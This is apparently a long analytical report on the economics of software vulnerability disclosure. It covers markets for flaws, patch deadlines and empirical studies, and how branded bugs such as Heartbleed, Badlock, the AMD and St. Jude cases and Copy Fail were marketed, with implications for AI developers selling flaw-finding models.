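The table applies Kannan and Telang's formulas to one pair of values from their graphs, M = 6 and a maximum loss of 100 units per user. It assumes no chance of finding the flaw by luck (γ = 0). Costs are averages across all users.

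| Arrangement | Reward to finder | Chance that the hacker is first | Attack losses | Fees | Total cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body that pays nothing | 0 | 42% | 13.9 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Firm that leaks | 7.9 | 22% | 11.9 | 7.1 | 19.0 |
| Firm that does not leak | 1.7 | 37% | 12.6 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| Public body that pays finders | 6.4 | 25% | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 |

The firm makes about 19 times as much profit if it leaks the flaws it buys. Without a leak, a subscription helps only when the finder discovers the flaw first and the hacker then discovers it too. This happens about 2% of the time, so the firm can charge only 1.0. If the firm leaks, every flaw it buys threatens anyone without a subscription. The subscription then prevents an attack 48% of the time, and the fee rises to 21.2.

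For the two-thirds of users who do not subscribe, the chance of an attack rises from 42% under the public body to 69% under the firm that leaks. For subscribers, it falls to 22%. Since subscribers have the most to lose, total attack losses fall slightly, and users as a group are worse off only because of the fees.

Kannan and Telang conclude that the unregulated firm is "almost always" worse for users than the public body, even when volunteers report nothing and the public body is therefore useless. When γ is zero, the firm does better only for some combinations of low search costs and large losses, and even then the public body overtakes it once volunteers find enough vulnerabilities.

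The paper's argument that society as a whole loses is weaker. It leaves out fees because they only move money from users to the firm, but it counts rewards as a loss, even though they also only move money, from the firm to the finder. Counted this way, the total cost in the example is 15.7 with the leaking firm and 13.9 with the public body. If we count only the cost of the finder's effort instead of the rewards, the firm's total is 13.8, about the same as the public body's. The findings that users lose and that the firm gains by making outsiders less safe are stronger.

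None of this is evidence that iDefense leaked anything. Kannan and Telang derive a motive from a model, and the only support they mention is that many people in the industry believed security firms were "scaring" the market to raise demand.

### When a firm or a public buyer does better

A firm that cannot leak, or chooses not to, does better than the unpaid public body as long as volunteers find little. At the values in the table, the public body does better once γ exceeds about 12%. Beyond that point, the firm mostly charges for information that volunteers would have given everyone for free.

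The best arrangement in the model is a public body that pays finders, because it discourages the hacker without shutting out users who cannot afford a subscription. In the example, the rewards cost taxpayers 2.4 on average, but the total is still well below that of any other arrangement. Kannan and Telang suggest that public recognition might work in place of money. They ignore the cost of setting up such a body and assume it knows the right reward to offer.

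The same formulas give some idea of how cheaper AI discovery might affect users. If searching becomes a third cheaper for both the finder and the hacker (M = 4), the total cost to users rises from 13.9 to 20.8 under the unpaid public body, because the hacker searches harder and nobody is paid to compete. The total rises from 12.9 to 18.0 under the firm that does not leak, and from 19.0 to 24.7 under the firm that does. It falls from 8.4 to 7.6 under the public body that pays finders, although the rewards then cost taxpayers 5.0. Relying on volunteers therefore becomes more dangerous as searching gets cheaper, unless AI also makes volunteers much more productive.

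In the model, a warning protects users immediately. This leaves out an important step, because maintainers must first check reports and write patches. If they are already overloaded, paying for more reports may achieve little.

### Deadlines and the vendor's patch

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, study the vendor, to which Kannan and Telang give little attention. In their model, a public body keeps the flaw secret for a set period, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, because it bears the whole cost of patching quickly but only part of its users' losses. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor.

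Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a patch in t days costs the vendor $900,000 divided by t. Until the flaw is patched, users lose $1,000 a day if it is secret, because attackers may find it on their own, and $20,000 a day if it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses.

| Deadline | Day of patch | Patch cost plus users' losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $75,000 |
| 30 days | 30 | $60,000 |
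| 10 days | 13 | About $145,000 |

The 30-day deadline halves the vendor's delay. The 10-day deadline speeds up the patch further, but missing it by three days costs the vendor less than meeting it. Attackers can use the public flaw during those three days, so a deadline that is too short can be worse than none.

Arora, Telang and Xu assume that whoever sets the deadline wants to reduce the total cost to society. A finder that sells protection has other interests. Its product is worth most during the three days between disclosure and patch, so it has a reason to prefer a 10-day deadline to a 30-day one. But it also needs vendors to take its next report seriously, which is a reason to give them more time.

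In an extension of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, such as by filtering out attacks. This gives the public body more leverage, so it can shorten the protected period. But the total cost can rise, because the danger then falls on users who can't protect themselves this way. A defensive product that only some companies can afford could have the same effect.

A software vendor that also sells protection, such as Microsoft, could in principle make some money when a slow patch leaves customers exposed for longer. But Microsoft has far more to lose than most companies if customers stop trusting its software, and the motive alone is not evidence that it delays patches.

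### Warning some users first

*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) contains the closest model of a restricted access programme. Its coordinator, like the public body in the other models, wants to minimise society's losses. In one extension, the coordinator tells selected users about a flaw before the vendor has a patch. Cavusoglu et al. find that discovering flaws earlier always makes society better off, but that warning selected users early does not necessarily do so.

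An early warning could backfire if it leaks. Suppose 100 companies each have a 5% chance of losing $1 million before the patch arrives. If the coordinator warns 20 of them and they protect themselves fully, expected losses fall by $1 million. But if the warning leaks and the chance for the other 80 rises from 5% to 6.25%, their expected losses rise by $1 million, which cancels the saving. A smaller increase in risk would cancel it if more companies were left unwarned.

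Which organisations the coordinator warns matters as much as how many it warns. When a Project Glasswing partner such as Apple fixes its own software, it protects hundreds of millions of people outside the programme, whereas a bank that scans its private systems mostly protects itself and its customers. Glasswing began with organisations whose fixes protect many outsiders, so the early-warning problem is less severe than it would be if places were sold to the highest bidder.

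The users in the 2007 study received advance notice of a single flaw, but Glasswing's partners also received a model that can find new ones. A leaked warning loses its value once users install the patch, while a stolen account with access to such a model would stay useful until somebody closed it.

### What happened after real disclosures

Disclosure seems to make vendors patch faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues used records from CERT's coordination centre and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Their 2010 journal version reported about the same result, with disclosure multiplying the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half. Vendors were quicker to patch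 severe flaws and slower to patch flaws that the centre had not handled, perhaps because they trusted its analysis.

The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data that the same researchers had released, on flaws from 2001 to 2003, and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. The plot does not adjust for differences between flaws that become public and those that stay private, so the statistical estimates deserve more weight. Those estimates are still observational, because nobody randomly assigned flaws to public or private disclosure.

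In his doctoral thesis, *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (2008), Sam Ransbotham directly tested Kannan and Telang's worry about leaks. He analysed more than 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007, collected by the security firm SecureWorks from devices that watch its clients' networks for attacks. He compared flaws reported through two programmes that paid finders, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, with flaws reported in other ways. Attackers were just as likely to eventually exploit a flaw from the paid programmes, but they were less likely to do so in the first week and made fewer attempts overall.

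Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, similarly reported no reduction in the likelihood of exploitation, but later exploits and fewer alerts. The journal version (Ransbotham et al., 2012) says that paid programmes also reduce the "risk" of exploitation. This may not be a reversal, because the thesis analyses risk separately from whether attackers ever exploit a flaw, and "risk" probably refers to how soon they do.

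These results are evidence against the fear that paid programmes make everyone less safe, but they do not refute Kannan and Telang. The two programmes told vendors about the flaws they bought, so they resemble the firm that does not leak, which Kannan and Telang also expected to do fairly well. The data are therefore little guide to what a firm would do if it chose to leak. The alerts record attempted rather than successful attacks, and companies that pay for monitoring are probably better defended than most. Ramsey was chief technology officer of SecureWorks, which sells protection, although the firm had no obvious stake in this result.

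Publishing a flaw immediately, known as full disclosure, seems to help attackers move sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra reported in 2011, using alerts from 960 clients of a US security company, that it made attacks spread sooner and reach slightly more targets, though the total number of attacks fell slightly. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), they again found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets, but total volume did not change. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once, possibly because attackers exploit defenders who are already busy. If that pattern still holds, a careless disclosure would do more damage in 2026, when AI developers are reporting thousands of flaws.

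The price of an exploit may also affect how widely attackers use it. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017), a study of an underground market, found prices between $150 and $8,000. Attackers were more likely to use exploits that traders discussed a lot, while high prices limited large-scale use. AI that makes exploits cheaper to write could weaken the effect of price. The link with discussion is harder to interpret, since traders may talk most about the exploits that work best.

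Disclosure also costs vendors money. Telang and Wattal (2007) examined roughly 150 announcements of flaws and found that the vendor's share price fell by about 0.6% on average. The fall was larger for severe flaws and when no patch was ready. For a company worth $100 billion, the average fall is $600 million, which is a strong reason to have a patch ready before the news comes out. It could also tempt a finder that competes with the vendor to disclose flaws. OpenAI's Chrome findings, for example, concerned a rival's product, but Google had a fix, so Telang and Wattal's results suggest less damage. Investors have had two decades to get used to such announcements, so the average effect is probably smaller now.

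### From leaked flaws to perceived danger

AI developers have little reason to leak the flaws they find, so they resemble the firm in Kannan and Telang's analysis that does not leak. Anthropic and OpenAI report flaws to maintainers, and users who install the fix no longer need to pay for protection against that flaw. Much of what the companies sell is the ability to search a customer's own code, where the flaws may affect nobody else. A developer caught leaking would also lose maintainers' cooperation and probably many of its largest customers.

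The price such a firm can charge depends on the chance that attackers will find the same flaws independently, which was only about 2% in the example above. When a developer warns that attackers will soon have models as good as its own, it implies to customers that this chance is rising. The warning may be accurate, but customers pay according to what they believe, so a developer can raise the price of protection by changing their beliefs without making anyone less safe.

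Suppose again that a company has a 10% chance of losing $1 million. If a developer persuades it that the chance is 30%, it will pay up to $300,000 for protection worth $100,000. This causes no additional attacks, but the company overpays by up to $200,000. Understating the danger can cost the company about as much. If the chance has risen to 30% and the company still believes it is 10%, it will refuse to pay $150,000 for protection worth $300,000. The economics of leaking therefore gives a reason to prefer more accurate developers, but no general reason to prefer quieter ones.

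Kannan and Telang assume that buyers know the true risks, so their model can't be used to estimate how far a seller could mislead buyers. As in cheap-talk theory, buyers who know that the seller profits from fear will discount some of its claims. A large bank with its own security team is probably better at this than a small water company.

They also assume that the firm has no competitors. A bank frightened by Anthropic's warnings in 2026 could buy protection from OpenAI, Google or an established security firm. A developer has less reason to raise alarm about AI attacks in general because it must share the resulting sales with its rivals. Claiming that its own model is far ahead of the others brings customers to that developer alone. If commercial interest distorts what developers publish, we should expect more distortion in comparisons between models than in general warnings about attackers.

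### Selling the means to search

In all these economic models, the seller offers information or protection. AI developers also sell vetted customers AI models that can find flaws and write exploits, which changes the cost of searching. Kannan and Telang assume that the finder and the hacker have the same cost, but we can extend their equations to give each a different one. We start from the case where a public body pays finders 6.4 and the hacker is first 25% of the time. Halving only the finder's cost lowers that figure to 11%. Halving both costs raises it to 30%, which is worse than if nobody had the new tool.

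These figures are illustrative, but they support the basic argument for restricted access, that a powerful tool does the most good while only defenders have it. They also show how much that benefit depends on vetting who gets access. US officials had this concern about the South Korean company on Anthropic's access list. OpenAI faces the same problem with Daybreak Red, as does Google with its Fairwind Program.

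An attacker can also get a capable model without breaking into any of these programmes, by waiting for a similar open-weight model, which Stamos estimates would take about six months. The length of this delay affects both the public benefit of restricted access and the developer's sales, and the developer is among the few organisations with good evidence about it. The developer could profit from forecasting a short delay, which encourages customers to buy immediately, or a long one, which makes the model look exceptional and the restrictions look effective.

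## What happened when security firms named and marketed the bugs they found?

Security firms have been finding flaws and selling protection for decades, so their record can show how such firms behave in practice, which economic models can't. Since 2014, some have given a flaw they found a name, a logo and a website, making it what people in the trade call a branded vulnerability. In a few cases, outsiders have documented the flaw well enough for us to compare the announcement with the facts. Journalists and researchers mostly write about flaws that were very serious or very controversial, so these cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

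### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is open-source software that encrypts the connections to a large share of the world's websites. Its Heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. From March 2012, new versions of OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever the server held in the next 64 kilobytes of memory, which might include passwords or the private keys the site's encryption depended on.

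Google and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found the flaw separately within two weeks. Codenomicon sold tools for testing software, including Defensics, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it misbehaves. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, give this order of events:

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 March | Neel Mehta of Google finds the flaw, and Google patches its own servers |
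| 31 March | CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, gets a private warning and patches |
| 1 April | Google tells OpenSSL |
| 2 April | Codenomicon finds the flaw |
| 3 April | Codenomicon tells Finland's National Cyber Security Centre |
| 5 April | Codenomicon buys the address heartbleed.com |
| 7 April | The Finnish centre tells OpenSSL, which publishes a fix the same day |

Eronen (2014), who worked on the case at the Finnish centre, puts Codenomicon's discovery a day later, on the morning of 3 April. Whichever date is right, the company owned the web address two days before anyone in Finland contacted OpenSSL. Zalewski (2014), a security researcher at Google, called this "somewhat perplexing" on a public mailing list. According to Eronen, Codenomicon reported the flaw to the centre within hours, but the centre then spent several days reproducing it and writing a technical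 report, which explains some of the delay. The company therefore did not hold back its report to finish the logo, but it was preparing publicity before its warning had reached OpenSSL's developers.

The second discovery also brought the announcement forward. Sovanto, another specialist at the centre, recalled in a talk (2014) that the centre sent its report to OpenSSL at 18:19 on 7 April. OpenSSL already suspected that somebody was leaking the flaw, so it decided that waiting was too dangerous and published at about 21:00. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper, whose products all needed fixing, had no advance notice.

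John Edgar of the hosting company DigitalOcean complained to eWeek that Codenomicon had treated the Heartbleed flaw as "a marketing and PR play". Codenomicon's chief marketing officer replied that "our intent was never to market". Its chief research officer said that staff had written the website's questions and answers to help software makers, and published them because the news came out much sooner than expected. Sovanto's timeline fits that explanation. But Codenomicon had also wanted to reach people well outside the security profession, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How and why the 'Heartbleed' bug got its name* (2014), and the logo of a heart dripping blood suited that aim.

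The flaw deserved the attention it got, since Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites were initially vulnerable. For the upper figure, they found that 60% of these sites supported Heartbeat two days after the announcement, and that 91% of those ran on affected server programs. For the lower figure, they used an earlier survey in which 33% of sites supported newer encryption standards that OpenSSL had introduced alongside Heartbeat. About 73% of those sites ran on affected programs.

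Codenomicon had put the share at 66%. That was the combined market share of two server programs, Apache and Nginx, but some sites that used them were not vulnerable because they had an older version of OpenSSL or had turned Heartbeat off. The company was right that the flaw was grave, but its figure was too high by at least a fifth and perhaps by a factor of nearly three. The figure was probably a hasty guess rather than a sales trick. Few readers would have questioned it, because the rest of the warning was sound.

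Attack counts were just as easy to misread. Durumeric and colleagues recorded 5,948 attempts to exploit Heartbleed on the networks they watched in April, starting 21.5 hours after disclosure. About two-thirds of the attempts came from two popular services that scanned websites for the flaw.

Codenomicon did well out of Heartbleed, though nobody can say what the firm would have been worth without it. In April 2015 the software company Synopsys (2015) announced that it was buying Codenomicon for an undisclosed sum. The press release mentioned Heartbleed three times, once to promote Defensics as the tool "used to discover" it. Google had found the flaw first, but it had no such tool to sell and gave the flaw no name. Commercial interest may therefore explain why Heartbleed had a logo, but the flaw was dangerous regardless of how it was marketed.

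### Badlock

Other bug finders soon copied the idea. When a major flaw turned up in the Unix program Bash later in 2014, one researcher joked that it was "not big until there's a logo", according to Axios' *How Heartbleed turned vulnerabilities into brands* (2019). Another researcher replied with a logo and a name, Shellshock.

In 2016 the German company SerNet went further and publicized a bug's name and logo before disclosing its details. SerNet sold services for Samba, an open-source program that lets Linux and other Unix-like computers share files and printers with Windows. SerNet employee Stefan Metzmacher, also a core Samba developer, had found a flaw that affected both Samba and Windows. About three weeks before the fixes were ready, SerNet put up a website that named the flaw Badlock and gave it a logo. eWeek's *Badlock Bug Looms Large as April Deadline Nears* noted that the site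 used the same template as Heartbleed's. Loeb (2016) quotes the site's promise that SerNet, the Samba team and Microsoft would disclose "a severe bug" on 12 April, with no details until then. Trend Micro's *Is Badlock Naming and Marketing Doing More Harm Than Good?* reports that SerNet told administrators to "mark the date" and said it was "pretty sure" that exploits would follow soon afterwards.

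On the day of disclosure, Badlock turned out to require an attacker who could already intercept traffic between two machines. The security company Rapid7 (2016) pointed out that such an attacker probably had worse attacks available. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below its top grade, and thought exploitation unlikely, according to CIO's *Microsoft, Samba Badlock flaw not critical, but serious enough*. Ullrich (2016) wrote in *BadLock Vulnerability (CVE-2016-2118)* that the flaw was not quite what everybody had been waiting for, but that administrators should still take it seriously and patch.

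Red Hat, which distributes Samba with its version of Linux, rated the problem critical, as Softpedia noted. Microsoft's rating differed, but it was grading the effect on Windows, so the two ratings do not necessarily conflict. SerNet's announcement covered both Samba and Windows, and calling a flaw "severe" can be fair for one product and exaggerated for another.

The early announcement had some benefits. Administrators could keep the release day free, and the fixes for Samba and Windows came out together, a coordination that Heartbleed's finders had not achieved. A Red Hat strategist told eWeek that his company had worked on the patches with the others for many months. But the announcement also gave hackers three weeks to look for a flaw whose location they roughly knew. A critic quoted by The Register (2016) said that the speculation had drawn attention away from "dozens of truly severe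 vulnerabilities", although he gave no evidence that anyone had fixed those late.

SerNet got publicity for its services, which SecurityWeek describes as one purpose of the site. It also got a good deal of criticism. Much of it came on 12 April, because SerNet had told everyone in advance that they could check its claim of a "severe" bug that day, after three weeks in which they could not. An AI developer that announces thousands of unfixed flaws makes a similar claim, but there is no single date on which outsiders can check all of it.

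### Reports that move share prices

Codenomicon and SerNet stood to gain customers. Other finders have had a more direct interest because they could profit from a fall in the share price of the company whose product they criticised. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later for less, and so makes money if bad news drives the price down.

On 13 March 2018 an Israeli company, CTS Labs, announced flaws in AMD's Ryzen and EPYC processors. It had given AMD 24 hours' notice instead of the usual 90 days, though it had registered the address AMDFlaws.com the month before. CTS was less than a year old and seemed to have four staff, two of them with ties to financial groups, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's supposed chip security flaws are being called into question*. Its report ended by stating that CTS "may have, directly or indirectly, an economic interest" in the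 shares of the companies it discussed, as quoted in Axios' *AMD chip flaw disclosure report met with industry skepticism* (2018).

The short seller Viceroy Research then published its own report, using the CTS findings to argue that AMD was worth "$0.00" and would have to file for bankruptcy. Viceroy said openly that it was betting against the shares. SearchSecurity cites a Reuters report that short selling of AMD had jumped on the Friday and Monday before publication. CTS said it had shown the report only to the companies concerned and to an outside reviewer, Guido, who denied passing it on and said he had no position in AMD. It remains unclear whether CTS and Viceroy were connected, or whether CTS made any money.

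The flaws were real. PC Gamer's *AMD downplays the severity of recent security allegations related to Ryzen* reports that AMD analysed them and concluded that they were less serious than CTS had said. AMD had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its argument was fair, because an attacker needed administrator rights on the machine to use any of the flaws. Nothing in the findings came close to supporting the claim that AMD was worthless. Most of the exaggeration was in what Viceroy inferred from the flaws.

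The disclaimer did not help readers much. A firm could truthfully say it "may have" an interest whether it had bet heavily against AMD or not at all, and a lawyer would probably recommend the phrase either way.

In the St. Jude Medical case, by contrast, the financial motive was public. MedSec, a security company, studied pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from several manufacturers and took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, rather than to St. Jude. Carson Block, the founder of Muddy Waters, said that he bet against St. Jude's shares after seeing the research. He agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profit, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2016). The two firms published on 25 August 2016, saying that attackers might be able to speed up the devices or drain their batteries. Pressman (2016) reports in *Hacking Report on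 St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* that the shares fell by as much as 10% that day and closed about 5% lower.

Four days later, St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" in a statement carried by DOTmed and said it would have preferred to see the details first. The next day, University of Michigan researchers, including a cardiologist, disputed part of the evidence. Muddy Waters had presented certain error messages as proof of a successful "crash attack". The Michigan team produced the same messages but reached "strikingly different conclusions", according to the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016). The team showed that the evidence did not prove the attack, but did not show that the devices were safe.

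St. Jude sued on 7 September, accusing both firms of spreading false information to manipulate its share price. Later that autumn, another group of experts tested the devices and supported MedSec. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who took part, describes the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical* as independent validation, though Muddy Waters had engaged the experts for its defence. In January 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a government cybersecurity team confirmed vulnerabilities in the Merlin@home transmitter, a box in the patient's home that collects data from the implant. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, noted that the recalls and halted sales Muddy Waters had predicted had not happened. Green adds that the FDA later recalled many of the devices.

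The report, which a short seller paid for, was right about the vulnerabilities, but at least one of its demonstrations did not prove its point. The same profit motive lay behind the sound claims and the unsound one, so readers could not use it to decide which claims to accept.

The timing made the arrangement especially troubling. The shares fell on the first day, the Michigan team responded on the sixth, and the FDA took more than four months. A short seller could have taken its profit before any of the checks arrived. A firm that sells testing tools or subscriptions has to keep its customers for years, during which they may find out that it exaggerated. Most AI developers' defensive products also depend on keeping customers. But a developer with listed shares, or one about to list them, can also benefit from an announcement within hours. A check that comes six months later may do little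 to deter it from exaggerating for that quick gain.

### Copy Fail, a branded flaw found with an AI tool

In 2026 the security company Theori branded a flaw it had found with its own AI product. Theori researcher Taeyang Lee used Xint Code, a code-analysis tool in the company's AI testing platform. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), he reported the flaw to the Linux kernel's security team on 23 March, and the team assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-31431 on 22 April. Theori announced it about a week later under the name Copy Fail.

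Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory for quick access. The Copy Fail flaw let an ordinary user write four bytes of their choice into the copy of any file they were allowed to read, as the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) explains. An attacker could use this to tamper with a trusted program and take over the machine. The attacker must already have some access, so the flaw is most dangerous on computers that many people share. It affected most versions of Linux released since 2017.

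Outsiders largely agreed that Copy Fail was serious. Its severity score was 7.8 out of 10. The security company Tenable, in *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, gave it special attention because a working exploit was public and attackers had used similar Linux flaws before. By 1 May the US government's cybersecurity agency had added it to a list of vulnerabilities under active attack and given federal agencies until 15 May to patch, according to Borecraft (2026). Microsoft's fix for the version of Linux that runs inside Windows was not due until 12 May. Theori had given the kernel's maintainers about five weeks' notice, but some downstream vendors still had no fix to offer when the exploit came out.

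Copy Fail resembles Heartbleed more than Badlock, because its name drew attention to a flaw that deserved it. It is harder to know how much credit the AI tool deserves. Anyone can reproduce the flaw, but outsiders did not see how much Lee contributed, how many false alarms he had to discard, or how many flaws the tool missed. The University of Toronto credits Lee, "assisted by" the Xint Code team and its AI analysis, which leaves unclear how much each contributed. There was similar uncertainty in 2015, when Synopsys advertised Defensics as the tool that had discovered Heartbleed. A confirmed flaw proves that the finder's warning was true, but it is only weak evidence that a customer who buys the finder's tool will make similar discoveries.

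Theori at least published enough for others to study the method. The Chinese security company Antiy argues in *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers could learn more from Copy Fail than from Anthropic's "somewhat veiled" account of Mythos Preview. The comparison is a little unfair, because Antiy sells security products itself and Anthropic was withholding details of flaws that hadn't been fixed yet.

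### Whether a name speeds up patching

People who find bugs often defend publicizing them by saying that it gets others to install the fix. The best data again concern Heartbleed. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites had been vulnerable, and only five still were 22 hours after the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues found that, among the million most popular sites, the share of encrypted sites that were vulnerable fell from 11.5% after two days to 3.1% after almost two months. But administrators would have hurried to fix such a dangerous flaw even if it had been identified only by a number instead of a name.

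The researchers compared the response to Heartbleed with the response to a flaw from 2008, before it was common to give bugs logos. Debian, a version of Linux, had been creating encryption keys from so small a range that attackers could try them all. The researchers grouped servers that shared a certificate (the digital document that proves a site's identity), since the same people probably ran them. They followed about 101,000 groups for Heartbleed and 41,000 for Debian, and found that owners patched Heartbleed somewhat faster.

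There are problems with attributing this to the name. Debian's users had to replace their keys as well as install a patch, which is more work. The researchers found that owners replaced certificates more slowly after Heartbleed than after the Debian bug, perhaps because nobody could be sure that an attacker had stolen a particular site's keys. But the comparison starts almost nine days after each disclosure, so it leaves out the days when publicity would have mattered most. The researchers thought that publicity had helped, but said that the exact causes were hard to determine.

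The researchers also ran a randomized experiment to test the effect of email rather than publicity. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, they looked up contacts for the owners of about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable and randomly split the contacts into two groups. They emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May. Eight days after the first emails, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the group not yet contacted. A plain message with a list of addresses had therefore raised the rate by 47%, even after three weeks of worldwide news coverage. All 17 recipients who answered a short survey already knew about Heartbleed. Most often, they had not controlled the remaining machines directly or had missed them in their own scans. The researchers wondered whether people would have responded as well to an email about a flaw they had never heard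 of.

According to CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities*, Secunia, a Danish company that tracked vulnerabilities for paying customers, reported that flaws with catchy names get more thorough patching than similar flaws without them. It also reported that more than 100 vendors had patched 600 products within 40 days of the Heartbleed news. It is hard to tell how much the names contributed, because finders tend to name flaws they already expect to be important.

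Cris Thomas of IBM told Axios in 2019 that his testers rarely found Heartbleed on clients' systems any more, but still found "boring old" MS08-067 and MS17-010, Microsoft's labels for two Windows flaws, all the time. Those flaws were also well known, since the Conficker worm spread through one and the WannaCry attack of 2017 through the other, and both made headlines around the world. If anything, they suggest that publicity is not enough to get a flaw patched everywhere. Red Hat likewise observes that Heartbleed itself was still around two years later, "despite all the press".

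Publicity can also lead people to fix flaws in the wrong order. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Axios that firms without a mature way of setting priorities fix branded flaws first, because customers and partners ask about them. Similarly, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the public body on which Kannan and Telang based their model, says in its disclosure guide that a brand does not make a flaw more dangerous but can force a software vendor to move staff from other cases to the one in the news. CERT/CC answers only "Maybe" to the question of whether this is good or bad for security. That answer is reasonable, since nobody seems to have measured how many other fixes are delayed as a result.

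One documented benefit is that other people started looking for flaws. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, a 2020 study, examined two decades of vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL. The number rose from an average of four a year before Heartbleed to about 30 a year from 2014 to 2016, with similar severity, and then fell to about seven. Many of those flaws had presumably been in OpenSSL all along. People evidently read the code more carefully after Heartbleed became famous, but here too the effect of the name can't be separated from that of the flaw's seriousness.

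### Vulnonym, an attempt at neutral names

If alarming names distort priorities, one answer is to take naming away from the people who profit from it. In 2015, the security company CrowdStrike announced a flaw called Venom, and much of the early dread turned out to be excessive. The Christian Science Monitor's *What the security industry can learn from the World Health Organization* describes how a critic then proposed copying the WHO's rules for naming diseases, so that names would not stoke fear, but the industry did not adopt the idea.

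In October 2020, CERT/CC set up a Twitter account, Vulnonym, that automatically gave every new CVE number a two-word name. According to SecurityWeek, the program picked an adjective and a noun from lists taken from Wiktionary, using the Cantor depairing function to turn each CVE number into two numbers. The standard version of the function turns 12,345 into 57 and 99, for example. It works like a grid with an adjective for every column and a noun for every row, where the squares are numbered along the diagonals from one corner. Each number belongs to exactly one square, so every flaw gets a different name without anyone choosing it.

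Leigh Metcalf of CERT/CC told the press that "not every named vulnerability is a severe vulnerability", and that discoverers often use sensational names to make their work more visible (Infosecurity Magazine's *CERT/CC Aims to Tackle FUD with New CVE-Naming Bot*). The names produced by CERT/CC's own bot, Vulnonym, were not always as neutral as she hoped. One early name was "Suggestive Bunny", and Ctrl blog's *The entirely predictable problems with the Vulnonym naming scheme* argued that random pairs of words were bound to cause trouble.

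Vulnonym did not show whether neutral names lead to better decisions, and CERT/CC did not design it to. According to Vumetric's summary of the announcement (2020), Metcalf said that it "really only tests whether names are more memorable than numbers" and that she expected researchers to keep naming flaws themselves. A proper test would show administrators the same flaw under a frightening name, a dull name and a number, and compare how soon they patched it and what other work they postponed to do so.

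The day after Badlock, Grooten (2016) argued in *It's fine for vulnerabilities to have names* that names do no harm as long as people do not take them too seriously. A name is easier to remember and harder to mistype than an identifier like CVE-2019-0123. But customers and company boards who ask about a branded bug usually have to take someone's word for how serious it is, so they are less able than experts to ignore the brand.

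### When the name belongs to a model

Since April 2026, the most famous name in vulnerability research has been that of an AI model, Mythos, rather than any of the flaws it found. The name works in some respects like a bug's brand. It gives journalists and executives one word for a technical danger that few of them can assess, and it helps a warning reach many more people than a list of CVE numbers would. Chief executives can ask their security teams whether the company is ready for Mythos, much as they once asked about Heartbleed. Security companies' shares fell about a day after the name became public.

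A named model differs from a named bug in several ways. Heartbleed was one mistake in one program. An administrator could find out in minutes whether a server had it, then install a fix that removed the danger. Mythos is a model that can find flaws in almost any program, so no patch removes the danger and no scan can show that a company is safe from it. A developer can also renew public interest in a model's name with every batch of findings and every new version, while interest in a branded bug fades as people install the fix.

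A model's name also helps sales more than a bug's name does. Codenomicon had to persuade people who had heard of Heartbleed to buy a product with a different name, Defensics. Anthropic sells access to Mythos under the same name that appears in its warnings, and OpenAI does the same with its GPT Cyber models, so every report about the danger also mentions the product. The name itself is not a sign of hype, since a company has to call its model something, whereas a bug already has a number and naming it is a choice.

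Naming a model also affects credibility differently from naming a bug. When Badlock disappointed people, SerNet had no other findings under that name to fall back on. A model's name covers thousands of findings, so a few spectacular, well-confirmed ones, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, can lend credibility to the many that nobody outside the developer has checked. A handful of false alarms would do little to reduce that credibility.

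Unlike the people who read about Badlock in March 2016, customers with access to a model can check the developer's claims themselves. They can run the model on their own code, count the real flaws among its reports, and compare the result with what a rival's model or an older scanner finds for the same money. A water company that has only read the announcement cannot do this, nor can anyone who fails the developer's vetting.

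## Which disclosure norms and laws already apply, and what do they miss?

A water company that cannot test a developer's model has to rely on the developer's announcement, so the rules for such announcements matter. The norms of coordinated disclosure apply, but they are mostly voluntary. Several laws also apply, including new ones on AI and much older ones on advertising and the sale of shares.

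### How long a finder should wait

Two international standards guide software makers in handling reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing the flaws internally. Neither sets a deadline in days, so finders choose their own. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), a guide from the disclosure project disclose.io, most of the industry has settled on 90 days, but CERT/CC's default is 45 and the Zero Day Initiative's is 120.

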